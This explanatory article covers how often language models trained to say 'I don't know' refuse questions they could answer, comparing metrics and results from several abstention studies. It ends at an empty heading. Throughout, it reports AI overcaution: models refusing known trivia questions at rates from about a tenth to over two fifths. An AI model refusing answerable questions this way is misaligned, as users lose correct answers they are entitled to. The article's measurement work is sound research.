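# How often language models refuse questions they can answer after being trained to say "I don't know"

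## What counts as a false abstention, and how studies count it

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities that it learned from a very large body of writing. Given a factual question, it will normally write an answer whether or not the training text left it with the fact. Some of these answers are fluent and false, and researchers call them hallucinations. One remedy is to train the model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Such a reply is an abstention, or a refusal. (Models also refuse requests that they treat as dangerous, which is a separate subject.)

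A model trained to say "I don't know" also declines some questions that it used to answer correctly. Each of these refusals is a false abstention, and many papers call the tendency over-refusal. The measured rate depends on the model, the training method, which questions the study treats as known, and what it divides the refusals by. The last two often change the rate severalfold.

Much of the research uses closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question but no documents, so a right answer has to come from what the model learned in training. A common source of questions is TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. Every question in it has an answer, so the only uncertainty is whether a given model can produce it.

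Without special training, models seldom abstain. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, for phrases such as "not sure" and found very few. Ordinary tests don't discourage guessing. If a test awards marks only for right answers, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, an argument by Kalai and colleagues that Moon (2026) restates in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

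The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is supervised fine-tuning. This trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the reply the trainers want, so that the wanted replies become more probable. For abstention, trainers first test the model on a set of questions. The questions it gets right keep a correct answer as their target, and the rest receive a fixed "I don't know" sentence. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists several research groups that build their training data this way, and warns that the tuned model may abstain too much or go on hallucinating. Both errors arise because the model has to generalize from the training questions to new ones, and it will sometimes treat a question it can answer as one it can't, or the reverse.

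### Deciding that a question is known

Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it knows a particular fact, so *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang et al., 2023) uses correct answers as a proxy for knowledge. But a model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Studies therefore usually sample several answers and call the question known if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen level, the known threshold.

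Yang and colleagues' Absolute method counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly in at least one of ten tries, while Cheng and colleagues require all ten. Cheng and colleagues apply their rule to both the training and test questions, so it determines what the model learns and how it is scored. Yang and colleagues use their rule only to sort the training data, and they score the model by comparing one reply before training with one reply after it for each question.

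Suppose the model has a fixed chance p of answering a question correctly on each attempt. The question passes the ten-in-ten test with probability p^10 and the one-in-ten test with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten passes the ten-in-ten test only about 35% of the time, while one it gets right one time out of ten passes the one-in-ten test about 65% of the time. A question it gets right half the time passes the one-in-ten test almost always and the ten-in-ten test about once in a thousand tries. If a trained model refuses that last question, the refusal would almost certainly count as a false abstention under the one-in-ten rule and as a success under the ten-in-ten rule.

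Under a ten-in-ten threshold, each refusal counted as a false abstention almost certainly discarded a right answer, but the count leaves out refusals of questions the model would have got right eight or nine times out of ten. A one-in-ten threshold includes those, but it also includes refusals of questions the model nearly always got wrong, where the user arguably gained from the refusal. Cheng and colleagues reasonably describe the choice as one between a conservative response strategy (a high threshold) and an aggressive one (a low threshold), though choosing a threshold for scoring the model afterwards is separate from choosing one for training it.

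Both studies grade answers automatically by checking whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the reply. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this check agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and over 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine. If a question counts as known only when all ten answers are marked correct, a single valid spelling that the check misses can make a known question count as unknown.

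### Replies before and after training

To measure what training changed, Yang and colleagues sort each test question by the model's replies before and after training. Each reply is correct, wrong or "I don't know", which makes nine combinations. The table uses their numbering for the nine cells, with invented counts for a model asked 100 trivia questions.

| Reply before training | Correct after | Wrong after | "I don't know" after | Total |
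|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | N1 = 26 | N4 = 4 | N7 = 10 | 40 |
| Wrong | N2 = 4 | N5 = 16 | N8 = 36 | 56 |
| "I don't know" | N3 = 0 | N6 = 1 | N9 = 3 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 49 | 100 |

The ten questions in N7 are the false abstentions. Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score is the share of originally correct questions that the trained model refuses:

over-conservativeness = N7 / (N1 + N4 + N7) = 10 / 40 = 25%

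This is a false-abstention rate in the strict sense. It is the number of false abstentions divided by the number of known questions, where a question counts as known if the model's single reply before training was correct.

Their prudence score captures the benefit. It takes the questions that the model did not answer correctly before training and still does not answer correctly, and gives the share of them that it now refuses:

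prudence = (N8 + N9) / (N5 + N6 + N8 + N9) = 39 / 56 = 69.6%

The questions in N2 and N3, which the model has begun to answer correctly, drop out of the calculation. The honesty score is the average of prudence and the complement of over-conservativeness:

honesty = ½ × (prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)) = ½ × (69.6% + 75%) = 72.3%

Because the honesty score is an average, models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that refuses every question has 100% prudence and 100% over-conservativeness, so its honesty score is 50%. A model that never refuses, and still misses some of the questions it previously got wrong, scores 0% on both measures, which also gives 50%. Honesty scores are therefore best read together with prudence and over-conservativeness.

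The four questions in N4, which the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after, have no score of their own. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to forgetting during training, which they want to distinguish from dishonesty, so they cover them with a separate measure of overall accuracy.

Accuracy on answered questions divides the correct answers by the questions that the model chose to answer:

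accuracy on answered questions = (N1 + N2 + N3) / (N1 + N2 + N3 + N4 + N5 + N6) = 30 / 51 = 58.8%

Before training, the same figure was 40 / 96, or 41.7%, so the model has improved a great deal by this measure, but it also gives ten fewer correct answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects that this measure ignores abstentions and so omits the coverage (the share of questions answered) that the model gave up to reach its accuracy. A model could score 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the other 99. The paper recommends comparing error rates at equal coverage. This is easy for a system with an adjustable confidence cut-off. A model that has learned a fixed refusal behavior has only one coverage and one error rate, so comparing it with another such model at a different coverage tells little.

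The truthful rate, which Cheng and colleagues treat as their most important figure, adds correct answers to refusals of unknown questions and divides by all questions. It needs labels from repeated sampling. Suppose that the invented model, sampled ten times per question before training, was right all ten times on 24 of the 100 questions and right at least once on 55, and that after training it refuses 4 of the 24 and 20 of the 55. Under the ten-in-ten rule, 45 of its 49 refusals fall on unknown questions:

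truthful rate = (30 correct answers + 45 refusals of unknown questions) / 100 = 75%

All 30 correct answers count here, including any that the model gave to questions on the unknown side of the line. Under the one-in-ten rule only 29 of the refusals fall on unknown questions, and the same replies earn a truthful rate of 59%. (In practice a study that changed its threshold would usually retrain the model too. The example holds the model fixed so that only the scoring changes.)

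The truthful rate of a model that refuses every question also depends on the threshold. Under the ten-in-ten rule, refusing all 100 questions would score 76%, one point more than the model in the example, because 76 of the questions are unknown. In Cheng and colleagues' TriviaQA test set, 54.95% of the questions are unknown, so a trained model's truthful rate there is informative only to the extent that it exceeds 54.95%.

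### Rates per known question and rates per question asked

The next table puts the invented model's refusals through four definitions of a known question and two denominators. Its replies are the same throughout.

| A question is known if | Known questions | Of these, refused after training | Rate per known question | Rate per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten sampled answers were correct | 24 | 4 | 16.7% | 4% |
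| the one reply before training was correct | 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 10% |
| at least one of ten sampled answers was correct | 55 | 20 | 36.4% | 20% |
| the question has an answer at all | 100 | 49 | 49.0% | 49% |

The eight figures range from 4% to 49%, and a paper could report any of them as its over-refusal rate without making an arithmetic error.

In the two columns of rates, the rate per question asked equals the rate per known question multiplied by the share of questions the model knows. Converting one rate to the other requires that share, which varies by model and question set. If two models each refuse a quarter of the questions they know, and one knows 40% of the test while the other knows 80%, their rates per question asked are 10% and 20%. Hard questions lower the rate per question asked because the model knows fewer of them. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-in-ten rule, Llama-2-7b-chat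 knows 45.05% of the TriviaQA test questions but only 24.65% of the Natural Questions set, so its rate of false abstentions per question asked cannot exceed 24.65% on Natural Questions, even if it refuses every question.

A published false-abstention rate depends on whether it is a share of all questions or only of the known ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Cheng and colleagues' model refuses known questions that make up 19.24% of the whole test set. Since 45.05% of the test questions were known, the model refuses 42.7% of the questions it knows.

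The last row of the table covers studies that give each question a fixed label, answerable or unanswerable, regardless of what the particular model could do. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research by Wen and colleagues, bases its whole scheme on such labels. It defines the over-conservativeness score as abstentions on questions that the model should answer, divided by all such questions, including those that the model gets wrong. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), the false-unknown rate is the fraction of answerable questions to which the model replies "I don't know". The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) uses Yang and colleagues' names, prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty, but computes the scores on fixed labels. The questions that its model should refuse concern such things as live prices and unknowable future events, and ordinary answerable questions serve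 as controls.

Under the fixed label, all 49 of the invented model's refusals on trivia count as false, because every trivia question has an answer. These include the 36 refusals on questions it used to get wrong, which are the refusals the training was meant to produce. The problem disappears if the control questions are so easy that the model knows every one, since the answerable questions are then the same as the known ones. A false-refusal rate over answerable questions therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are, and it is comparable to Yang and colleagues' score of the same name only when the control questions are easy for the model being tested.

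Some studies do not break down their results by known and unknown questions. They report only the total correct, wrong and refused replies, or combine these into a single figure such as the Truthful Helpfulness Score. For the invented model, the totals are 40 correct, 56 wrong and 4 refused before training, and 30, 21 and 49 after it. These totals are arithmetically consistent with any over-conservativeness score from 0% to 100%, because they do not show which questions changed category.

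### Recognising an "I don't know"

All of these rates depend on the study being able to tell an abstention from an answer. The simplest method is to search the reply for set phrases. Yang and colleagues class a reply as "I don't know" if it contains a sign such as "I'm not able to" or "I'm not familiar with". Cheng and colleagues train their models on one fixed refusal sentence and then search for it. This works well as long as the model repeats the sentence exactly. But after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply, their model occasionally reworded the refusal on questions about made-up entities, so they had to search for a shorter fragment of it.

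Phrase matching can also count an answer as a refusal. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024), a study of models that refuse whole topics, phrase matching alone had a false-positive rate of 13.1% on 934 replies that the researchers annotated by hand. Adding a rule based on reply length, meant to catch models that open with a refusal and then comply, lowered the rate to 8.8%. Those refusals weren't about missing knowledge, but models answering trivia questions also sometimes apologize and then give the answer.

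The alternative is to have another language model judge the reply. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, for this. Moon compared the two approaches on 240 randomly chosen replies. A model judge agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of them, and a string-based grader, which counts an abstention only if the first sentence contains a suitable phrase, agreed on 83.8%. On 60 further replies, picked because the two graders disagreed, the labels matched the model judge in 86.7% of cases and the string-based grader in 10.0%. The gap would probably be smaller in Cheng and colleagues' setting, because a single learned refusal sentence is easier for a string-based grader to detect than freely phrased refusals.

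Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. Suppose that three of the invented model's ten false abstentions read "I'm not sure, but I think it was Lisbon", and that Lisbon is right. If "I'm not sure" is on the list of signs, a phrase search like Yang and colleagues' counts all three as abstentions, and over-conservativeness stays at 25%. But their overall accuracy figure accepts any reply that contains the right answer, hedged or not ("loosely correct"), so it counts the same three replies as correct and rises from 30% to 33%. A judge who goes by content would count all three as answers, which lowers over-conservativeness to 17.5% and raises accuracy on answered questions to 33 / 54, or 61.1%. In *REIN* (2026), which tests models on mathematics and reasoning problems, the parser reads only the final answer and marks any mixture of an abstention and an answer as invalid. If the mixture stood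 in the final answer, the three replies would count neither as abstentions nor as correct answers. Wen and colleagues' survey instead proposes partial credit, a weighted sum of the abstaining part and the answering part.

Yang and colleagues rarely saw such mixed replies, so the choice of rule probably changes their scores little. The choice mattered more when Moon scored OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer. Two versions of the score differed by 0.309 points per question, and 0.273 of that came solely from whether an abstention meant a reply that in substance gave no answer or a reply with an abstaining phrase in its first sentence.

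## Before-and-after scores on the same questions

According to *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), researchers cannot determine recall, here the share of known questions that a trained model still answers, because they don't know which of the refused questions the model could have answered. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues get that information by pairing the model's replies from before and after training.

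Their main experiment used Llama-2-Chat-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's chat model, and 8,000 questions from the TriviaQA training set. They sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. Their three families of training methods differ in how they turn that share into a reply for the model to imitate.

### How each method labels its training questions

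The table shows the training targets for two questions, one the model got right in seven of its ten samples and one it never got right.

| Method | Target if right seven times in ten | Target if never right |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | one of the model's own correct answers | a fixed apology for being unable to answer |
| Confidence-Num | a correct answer, after a statement of about 70% confidence | the apology |
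| Confidence-Verb | a correct answer, after a statement of that confidence in words | the apology |
| Multisample | seven examples with correct answers and three with the apology | ten examples with the apology |

Absolute treats a question that the model got right once in ten tries the same as one it got right every time. The two Confidence methods use the same cutoff for refusing, but they also tell the model how reliable its answers were. Multisample labels each sampled answer separately instead of using a single cutoff, which multiplies the training set by ten and teaches the model to refuse some questions that it usually gets right.

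Yang and colleagues compared these with two simpler treatments. In the prompt-only condition, they did not train the model further but added an instruction that it may apologize and decline if it doesn't know the answer. In the control condition, they fine-tuned the model on the same 8,000 questions but used the reference answer wherever Absolute would have used the apology.

### Scores on TriviaQA

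All figures below are percentages. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions the model answered correctly before training that it now refuses. Among the questions it did not answer correctly either before or after training, prudence is the share it refuses.

| Method | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Fine-tuned control | 0 | 0 | 71.47 |
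| Prompt only | 12.50 | 33.77 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 9.94 | 47.70 | 71.30 |
| Confidence-Num | 12.38 | 61.11 | 69.80 |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.68 | 58.91 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 15.89 | 67.72 | 68.88 |

Every training method made the model refuse between a tenth and a sixth of the questions it had answered correctly before training. Multisample has the highest honesty score (75.9%, against 74.4% for Confidence-Num and 74.1% for Confidence-Verb), but it also refuses known questions most often. Confidence-Verb refuses a third fewer of them than Multisample, so someone who minded lost answers more than wrong ones would choose it despite its lower honesty score.

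### Why accuracy falls by less than the refusals

Before training, the model answered 73.71% of the test questions correctly. The Multisample version refuses 15.89% of those, so false abstentions make up 11.7% of all test questions (0.1589 × 73.71%). Yet accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other methods, in percentage points of all questions.

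| Method | Known questions refused | Fall in accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Confidence-Num | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Confidence-Verb | 7.9 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Multisample | 11.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

About one in thirteen of all the questions are ones that the Confidence-Verb model answered correctly before its training and refuses afterward. A reader who saw only the model's accuracy would conclude that the training did almost no harm.

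The gap exists because the model now gets some questions right that it used to get wrong, and each of these offsets a lost answer in the accuracy figure. This can happen even if the model has learned no new facts. A question that it gets right half the time has a one-in-four chance of being wrong in the first test and right in the second. Training on its own correct answers may also make those answers more likely. Answers that change from right to wrong lower accuracy, so the gains must be at least as large as the difference in the table.

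The other contribution comes from hedged answers, which Yang and colleagues' scoring can count both as abstentions and as correct. Without hedged answers, the Multisample model would have had to correctly answer more than a quarter of the questions it previously got wrong (6.9 points out of 26.3). That is a lot for a method that supplied no new facts, so hedging probably accounts for some of the 6.9 points.

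Yang and colleagues' easiest test supports this reading. PKQA ("prior known questions") contains 1,000 simple questions that the model itself generated and almost surely knows the answers to. The untrained model scores 100% on it, so training has no wrong answers to correct. The Multisample model refuses 9.40% of the questions, but its accuracy is 96.20%. These add up to 105.6%, so the study must have counted at least 5.6 of the 9.4 points of refusals as correct answers too. The Absolute model refuses 8.00% and has an accuracy of 95.90%, so its overlap is at least 3.9 points.

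Mixed replies make up more than half of the Multisample model's false abstentions on PKQA, although Yang and colleagues call them rare, which may well be true across all the tests. A user who gets a hedged correct answer loses some confidence in the model but still has the answer. So the fall in accuracy understates how often training made the model refuse questions it could answer, and the over-conservativeness score overstates how often users went without the right answer.

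Prompting has the smallest gap between refused questions and lost accuracy because it doesn't change the model's weights. The two nearly match, and most of the refused answers seem to have disappeared.

Accuracy can also fall without any refusals. On PKQA, the fine-tuned control never abstained, but its accuracy dropped from 100% to 87.70%. It had learned to give reference answers to questions beyond its knowledge, and it began to get easy questions wrong. All the methods that taught refusals kept their PKQA accuracy near 96%, so by this test alone, it is safer to train a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge than to train it to answer them.

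### Why a prompt alone costs 12.5%

The prompt-only model refused one in eight of its known questions, even though it had no training in abstention beyond whatever Meta had given it. At least half of all its refusals were on questions it had answered correctly without the extra instruction. (The known questions it refused make up 9.2% of the test, and its prudence of 33.77% on the remaining 26.3% of questions limits its other refusals to at most 8.9% of the test.) If it had refused at random, about 74% of its refusals would have been on known questions, so it did pick out the questions it didn't know, but only weakly.

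Letting a model abstain seems to change its behavior as well as what it reveals about its uncertainty. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, an undated personal project page that is not peer-reviewed, makes a similar comparison using nine open models and 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. Each model answered every question once with only formatting instructions and once with an added instruction to leave the answer blank when uncertain. The added instruction turned 17.4% of the wrong answers and 9.5% of the correct ones into abstentions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.9 to 11.8 points, so on average the models abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly, though there was no evidence of this for the GPT-oss models.

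*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that inviting a model to abstain can trigger refusals by itself. The researchers gave three commercial models true-or-false problems in logical reasoning, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. Although every problem had a definite answer, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an arbitrary word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word nearly as often. In one transcript, a model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

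Ling and colleagues then repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, without the extra option. The models got about 66% right. Guessing gives 50% on true-or-false items, so 66% is roughly what a model would score if it could solve a third of these problems and guessed the rest. Many of the abstentions therefore seem justified, although the paper says the models can answer correctly. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

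These problems state their premises in the text, so they test reasoning, while Yang and colleagues' questions test memory. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat-13B refused trivia for the same reason. Still, the 12.5% isn't a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, because a differently worded invitation might have produced a different figure.

### Sensitivity and willingness to refuse

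Across the trained models, prudence and over-conservativeness mostly rise together. Multisample refuses the most unknown questions and the most known ones, and Absolute refuses the fewest of both. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) explains this formally by modeling how likely the model is to refuse each question and how likely it is to get it wrong. It assumes that both tendencies follow a normal distribution, with some correlation between them. When the model refuses nothing, its rate of correct answers equals its overall accuracy. That rate falls as the model refuses more, reaching zero when it refuses everything. With a higher correlation, more of the refusals fall on questions the model would have got wrong, so it keeps more correct answers at any refusal rate between those extremes.

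A model can therefore refuse more unknown questions either because it distinguishes them better from known ones or because it has become more likely to refuse any question. Only the second change necessarily makes it refuse more known questions.

Yang and colleagues' scores are enough for a rough separation of the two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a measure of sensitivity called d′:

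d′ = z(prudence) − z(over-conservativeness)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses known and unknown questions equally often has a d′ of 0, however many it refuses. The next table gives d′ for TriviaQA and for Non-AmbigQA, a set of 5,325 items from Natural Questions that each have one clear reading. The untrained model answers 49.63% of the Non-AmbigQA questions correctly. The d′ values are calculated from the published scores and are approximate, because the prudence score leaves out questions that the model answers correctly only after training.

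| Method | d′, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, Non-AmbigQA | Prudence, Non-AmbigQA | Accuracy, Non-AmbigQA | d′, Non-AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.73 | 5.03% | 19.81% | 46.91% | 0.79 |
| Absolute | 1.23 | 9.80% | 30.98% | 47.51% | 0.80 |
| Confidence-Num | 1.44 | 12.22% | 47.30% | 47.02% | 1.10 |
| Confidence-Verb | 1.47 | 13.62% | 51.11% | 49.54% | 1.13 |
| Multisample | 1.46 | 24.37% | 64.73% | 44.26% | 1.07 |

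Confidence-Num, Confidence-Verb and Multisample separate known from unknown questions about equally well on both tests. Multisample is more prudent because it refuses more readily, which also leads to more false abstentions. This fits its training data, which includes refusals even on questions that most of its samples got right. The two Confidence methods use the same cut-off as Absolute, so their advantage over it must come from the confidence statements. Yang and colleagues also attribute the advantage to the information these statements give about expected accuracy.

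Training used only TriviaQA, and Multisample's over-conservativeness rose from 15.89% there to 24.37% on Non-AmbigQA, where the model is less often right and presumably less confident in its correct answers. As a share of all questions, false abstentions barely changed, from 11.7% on TriviaQA to 12.1% on Non-AmbigQA, because the model could answer a smaller share of the Non-AmbigQA questions to begin with. Accuracy on Non-AmbigQA fell by 5.4 points, again less than half the share of false abstentions.

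Abstention training causes far fewer false refusals when known and unknown questions are easy to tell apart. PUQA ("prior unknown questions") has 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have seen in training. Confidence-Num refuses 87.30% of them and 5.10% of PKQA, a set of questions the model very likely knows. Multisample refuses 86.20% and 9.40%, and the prompt-only model 28.90% and 1.50%. Nearly any method will look selective on a test built from such extremes. Most false refusals on ordinary trivia presumably involve questions between the two, which the model sometimes answers correctly.

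Switching to multiple-choice questions produced both the mildest and some of the worst results. After training on TriviaQA alone, the Multisample model seldom abstained on MMLU, a large test of school and professional subjects. It refused 4.15% of the questions it knew (over-conservativeness) and 9.53% of those it didn't (prudence). When Yang and colleagues added just 284 MMLU questions to the training data, prudence rose to 78.95%, but over-conservativeness rose to 44.61% and accuracy fell to 33.73%, compared with 47.17% for the untrained model. With the same addition, Confidence-Verb refused 5.30% of known questions and 14.64% of unknown ones, and its accuracy was 48.82%.

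### Other model sizes and families

Yang and colleagues repeated the prompt-only and Confidence-Verb conditions on Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 69.07 |
| 7B, prompt only | 36.63 | 62.12 | 44.58 |
| 7B, Confidence-Verb | 11.43 | 56.04 | 68.12 |
| 70B, untrained | 0 | 0.19 | 84.55 |
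| 70B, prompt only | 4.93 | 18.26 | 79.33 |
| 70B, Confidence-Verb | 6.51 | 51.44 | 83.10 |

The same sentence in the prompt made the 7B model refuse more than a third of its known questions and the 70B model about a twentieth. Most of this difference comes from how willing the models are to refuse rather than from self-knowledge, since the prompt-only d′ is 0.65 for the 7B model, 0.73 for the 13B model and 0.75 for the 70B model. The 7B model has the highest prudence of the three simply because it refuses so often.

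Confidence-Verb gives steadier results. Models trained with it refuse 11.43%, 10.68% and 6.51% of known questions, from the smallest model to the largest, and d′ rises from 1.36 to 1.47 to 1.55. Training makes the 70B model refuse slightly more known questions than the prompt does, but its prudence is nearly three times as high. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend.

The paper's appendix extends the comparison to 7-billion-parameter chat models from three other developers (InternLM, Qwen and Baichuan2). Confidence-Verb gave each model a higher honesty score than prompting did, which shows that the method carries over to models with different pretraining. The result is less informative about false abstention, because the honesty score can rise while a model refuses more questions it can answer.

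### What the helpfulness check can show

To see whether the training had made the model less useful in general, Yang and colleagues gave it everyday tasks such as summarization, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 and Auto-J, an open model built to evaluate other models' output, scored the replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | Auto-J score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.56 | 8.62 |
| Confidence-Verb | 5.54 | 8.61 |
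| Multisample | 5.52 | 8.56 |

The scores hardly change. A drop of 0.06 points in GPT-4's scores would correspond to refusing fewer than 1% of the requests if a refusal earned the lowest mark and nothing else differed. So learning to apologize on trivia doesn't appear to have made the model apologize much on tasks like drafting an email.

The check can't detect false abstentions on factual questions, because few of its requests depend on whether the model remembers a particular fact. The Multisample model's score barely fell on this check, yet the model refused 15.89% of its known trivia questions and 24.37% of its known questions in Non-AmbigQA. An average score also can't distinguish a few complete refusals from a slight decline in all the answers. Nor can the check establish that users would find the trained model equally helpful, since it leaves out cases where a person asks a factual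 question and receives an apology.

### Later work on newer models

More recent studies reuse parts of Yang and colleagues' design but measure different things. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers per question, as Multisample does, but gives more weight in training to questions the model usually gets right. Where the model's knowledge is insufficient, the training encourages it to output a special "I don't know" token, so refusals don't have to be recognized by their wording. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) builds on the idea behind the Confidence methods by training models to state, before answering, a confidence that matches their chance of being correct. It defines honesty alignment by the accuracy of that confidence, so nothing counts as a false abstention until someone chooses a confidence level below which the model should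 withhold its answer.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse problem in newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Models fine-tuned for a specialist task tend to stop admitting ignorance, and the researchers tried to restore the habit by returning selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning. A simple classifier could still tell from the fine-tuned model's internal activations whether a question was answerable, which suggests that the model kept this information but lost the habit of expressing it.

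Their measures are an F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions, which penalizes both missed and needless refusals, and the refusal difference, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. Neither measure gives the rate of false abstention, but it can sometimes be worked out from the two together. On FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises and answerable counterparts, a method called rehearsal had an F1 of 67.05% and a refusal difference of 2.28 points. If the set holds equal numbers of each kind, the model refused about 99% of the unanswerable questions and 97% of the answerable ones, and refusing every question would have given an F1 of 66.7%.

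On the same assumption, Shi and colleagues' method refused about 89% of the unanswerable questions and 71% of the answerable ones, compared with 50% and 27% before the repair. FalseQA was the method's weakest case. On the paper's test of questions about non-existent concepts, the repair raised the gap between the two refusal rates from 13.78 to 35.80 points, so the model became considerably better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Because these rates depend on fixed labels, they aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' 9.94% to 15.89%.

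## Known questions refused after supervised "I don't know" tuning

None of the models that Yang and colleagues trained refused more than 16% of the TriviaQA questions it had known. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model from the same Llama-2 family on TriviaQA questions, and it refused about 43% of the questions it had known. Their study, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, included experiments with different training labels and model sizes that help explain the difference.

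### From ten samples to one training target

Cheng and colleagues set aside a tenth of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions to check the model during training and trained it on the rest, 78,899 by their count. (Their two parts add up to 40 more than the whole, so one of the figures probably contains a typo.) They tested the model on 11,313 questions from TriviaQA's development set.

If Llama-2-7b-chat answered a question correctly in all ten samples, the training target was one of its own correct replies. For every other question, the target was the fixed refusal sentence. Training ran for ten passes over the data, and the final model was the version that did best on held-out questions. On the test, the model gave one reply per question by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable next token at every step.

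Cheng and colleagues took the idea of measuring knowledge by the share of correct samples from earlier work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question to train classifiers that predict how likely a model is to answer correctly. Each answer was a separate training example, so a question with 27 right answers contributed 27 examples of success and 3 of failure. Cheng and colleagues reduce the measurement to a yes or a no, so a question the model answered correctly nine times in ten gets the same target as one it never answered correctly.

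### From shares of all questions to a false-abstention rate

After training, the model answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% incorrectly. It refused the other 65.43%, made up of 46.19% that were unknown under the ten-in-ten rule and 19.24% that were known. In total, 45.05% of the test questions were known and 54.95% were unknown, and the remaining figures in the table below come from subtraction. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test.

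| Label before training | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (ten right out of ten) | 19.24 | 25.81 | 45.05 |
| Unknown (nine or fewer right) | 46.19 | 8.76 | 54.95 |
| Total | 65.43 | 34.57 | 100 |

After tuning, the model refused about 2,180 of the roughly 5,100 known questions, a false-abstention rate of 42.7% (19.24 / 45.05). It refused 84.1% of the unknown questions, and 82.6% of the answers it gave were correct.

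The known questions the model answered made up only 25.81% of the test, yet 28.57% of its replies were correct. At least 2.76 points of the correct answers must therefore have come from questions labelled unknown, nearly a third of the unknown questions it tried. So some of the refusals counted as successes in the 46.19% probably also deprived the user of a right answer.

OpenMOSS's *Say I Dont Know*, the paper's code repository, has two discrepancies that matter for checking these figures. Its example command for supervised training uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 0.00002, but the paper gives 0.0001. The results printed beside its supervised output file match the paper's figures for best-of-ten sampling, a different method, rather than those for supervised training.

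### Why the rate is several times higher than Yang and colleagues'

Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues' 7B model refused only 11.43% of its known questions. The most likely cause is the share of training targets that were refusals. Yang and colleagues' Absolute method made a target a refusal only if the model got the question wrong ten times out of ten. The 13B model got about 26% of the test questions wrong on a single attempt, so probably no more than a quarter of its training targets were refusals. Cheng and colleagues counted a question as unknown unless the model got it right ten times out of ten. Under that rule, 55% of the test questions are unknown, and the share in the training set is presumably similar. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model refuses more often as the proportion of refusals in its training data grows.

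The share of known questions also differs. It is 45.05% of the test here and 73.71% for Yang and colleagues' 13B model, so the same number of refusals gives a higher rate here. As a share of all questions asked, refusals of known questions differ less, at 19.24% against 7.3% to 11.7%.

But a strict definition of a known question also means that fewer refusals count as false, and that probably matters more here. Yang and colleagues measured the untrained 7B model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 69.07%. The trained model answered only 34.57% of the questions in Cheng and colleagues' set-up, so if the untrained model was about as accurate there, the trained model must have refused at least half of the questions it used to get right. Accuracy varies with the prompt and the marking, but even if the starting figure was only 60%, the trained model still refused at least 42% of the questions it used to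 get right. So the strict definition doesn't seem to inflate the 43% rate, which could well be higher by Yang and colleagues' definition.

The model stands out for how readily it refuses. Its ability to tell known from unknown questions is close to that of the Absolute model, with a d′ of about 1.18 compared with 1.23, though the comparison is rough because the two studies draw the line between known and unknown in different places.

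### What the fall "from 45.05% to 28.57%" compares

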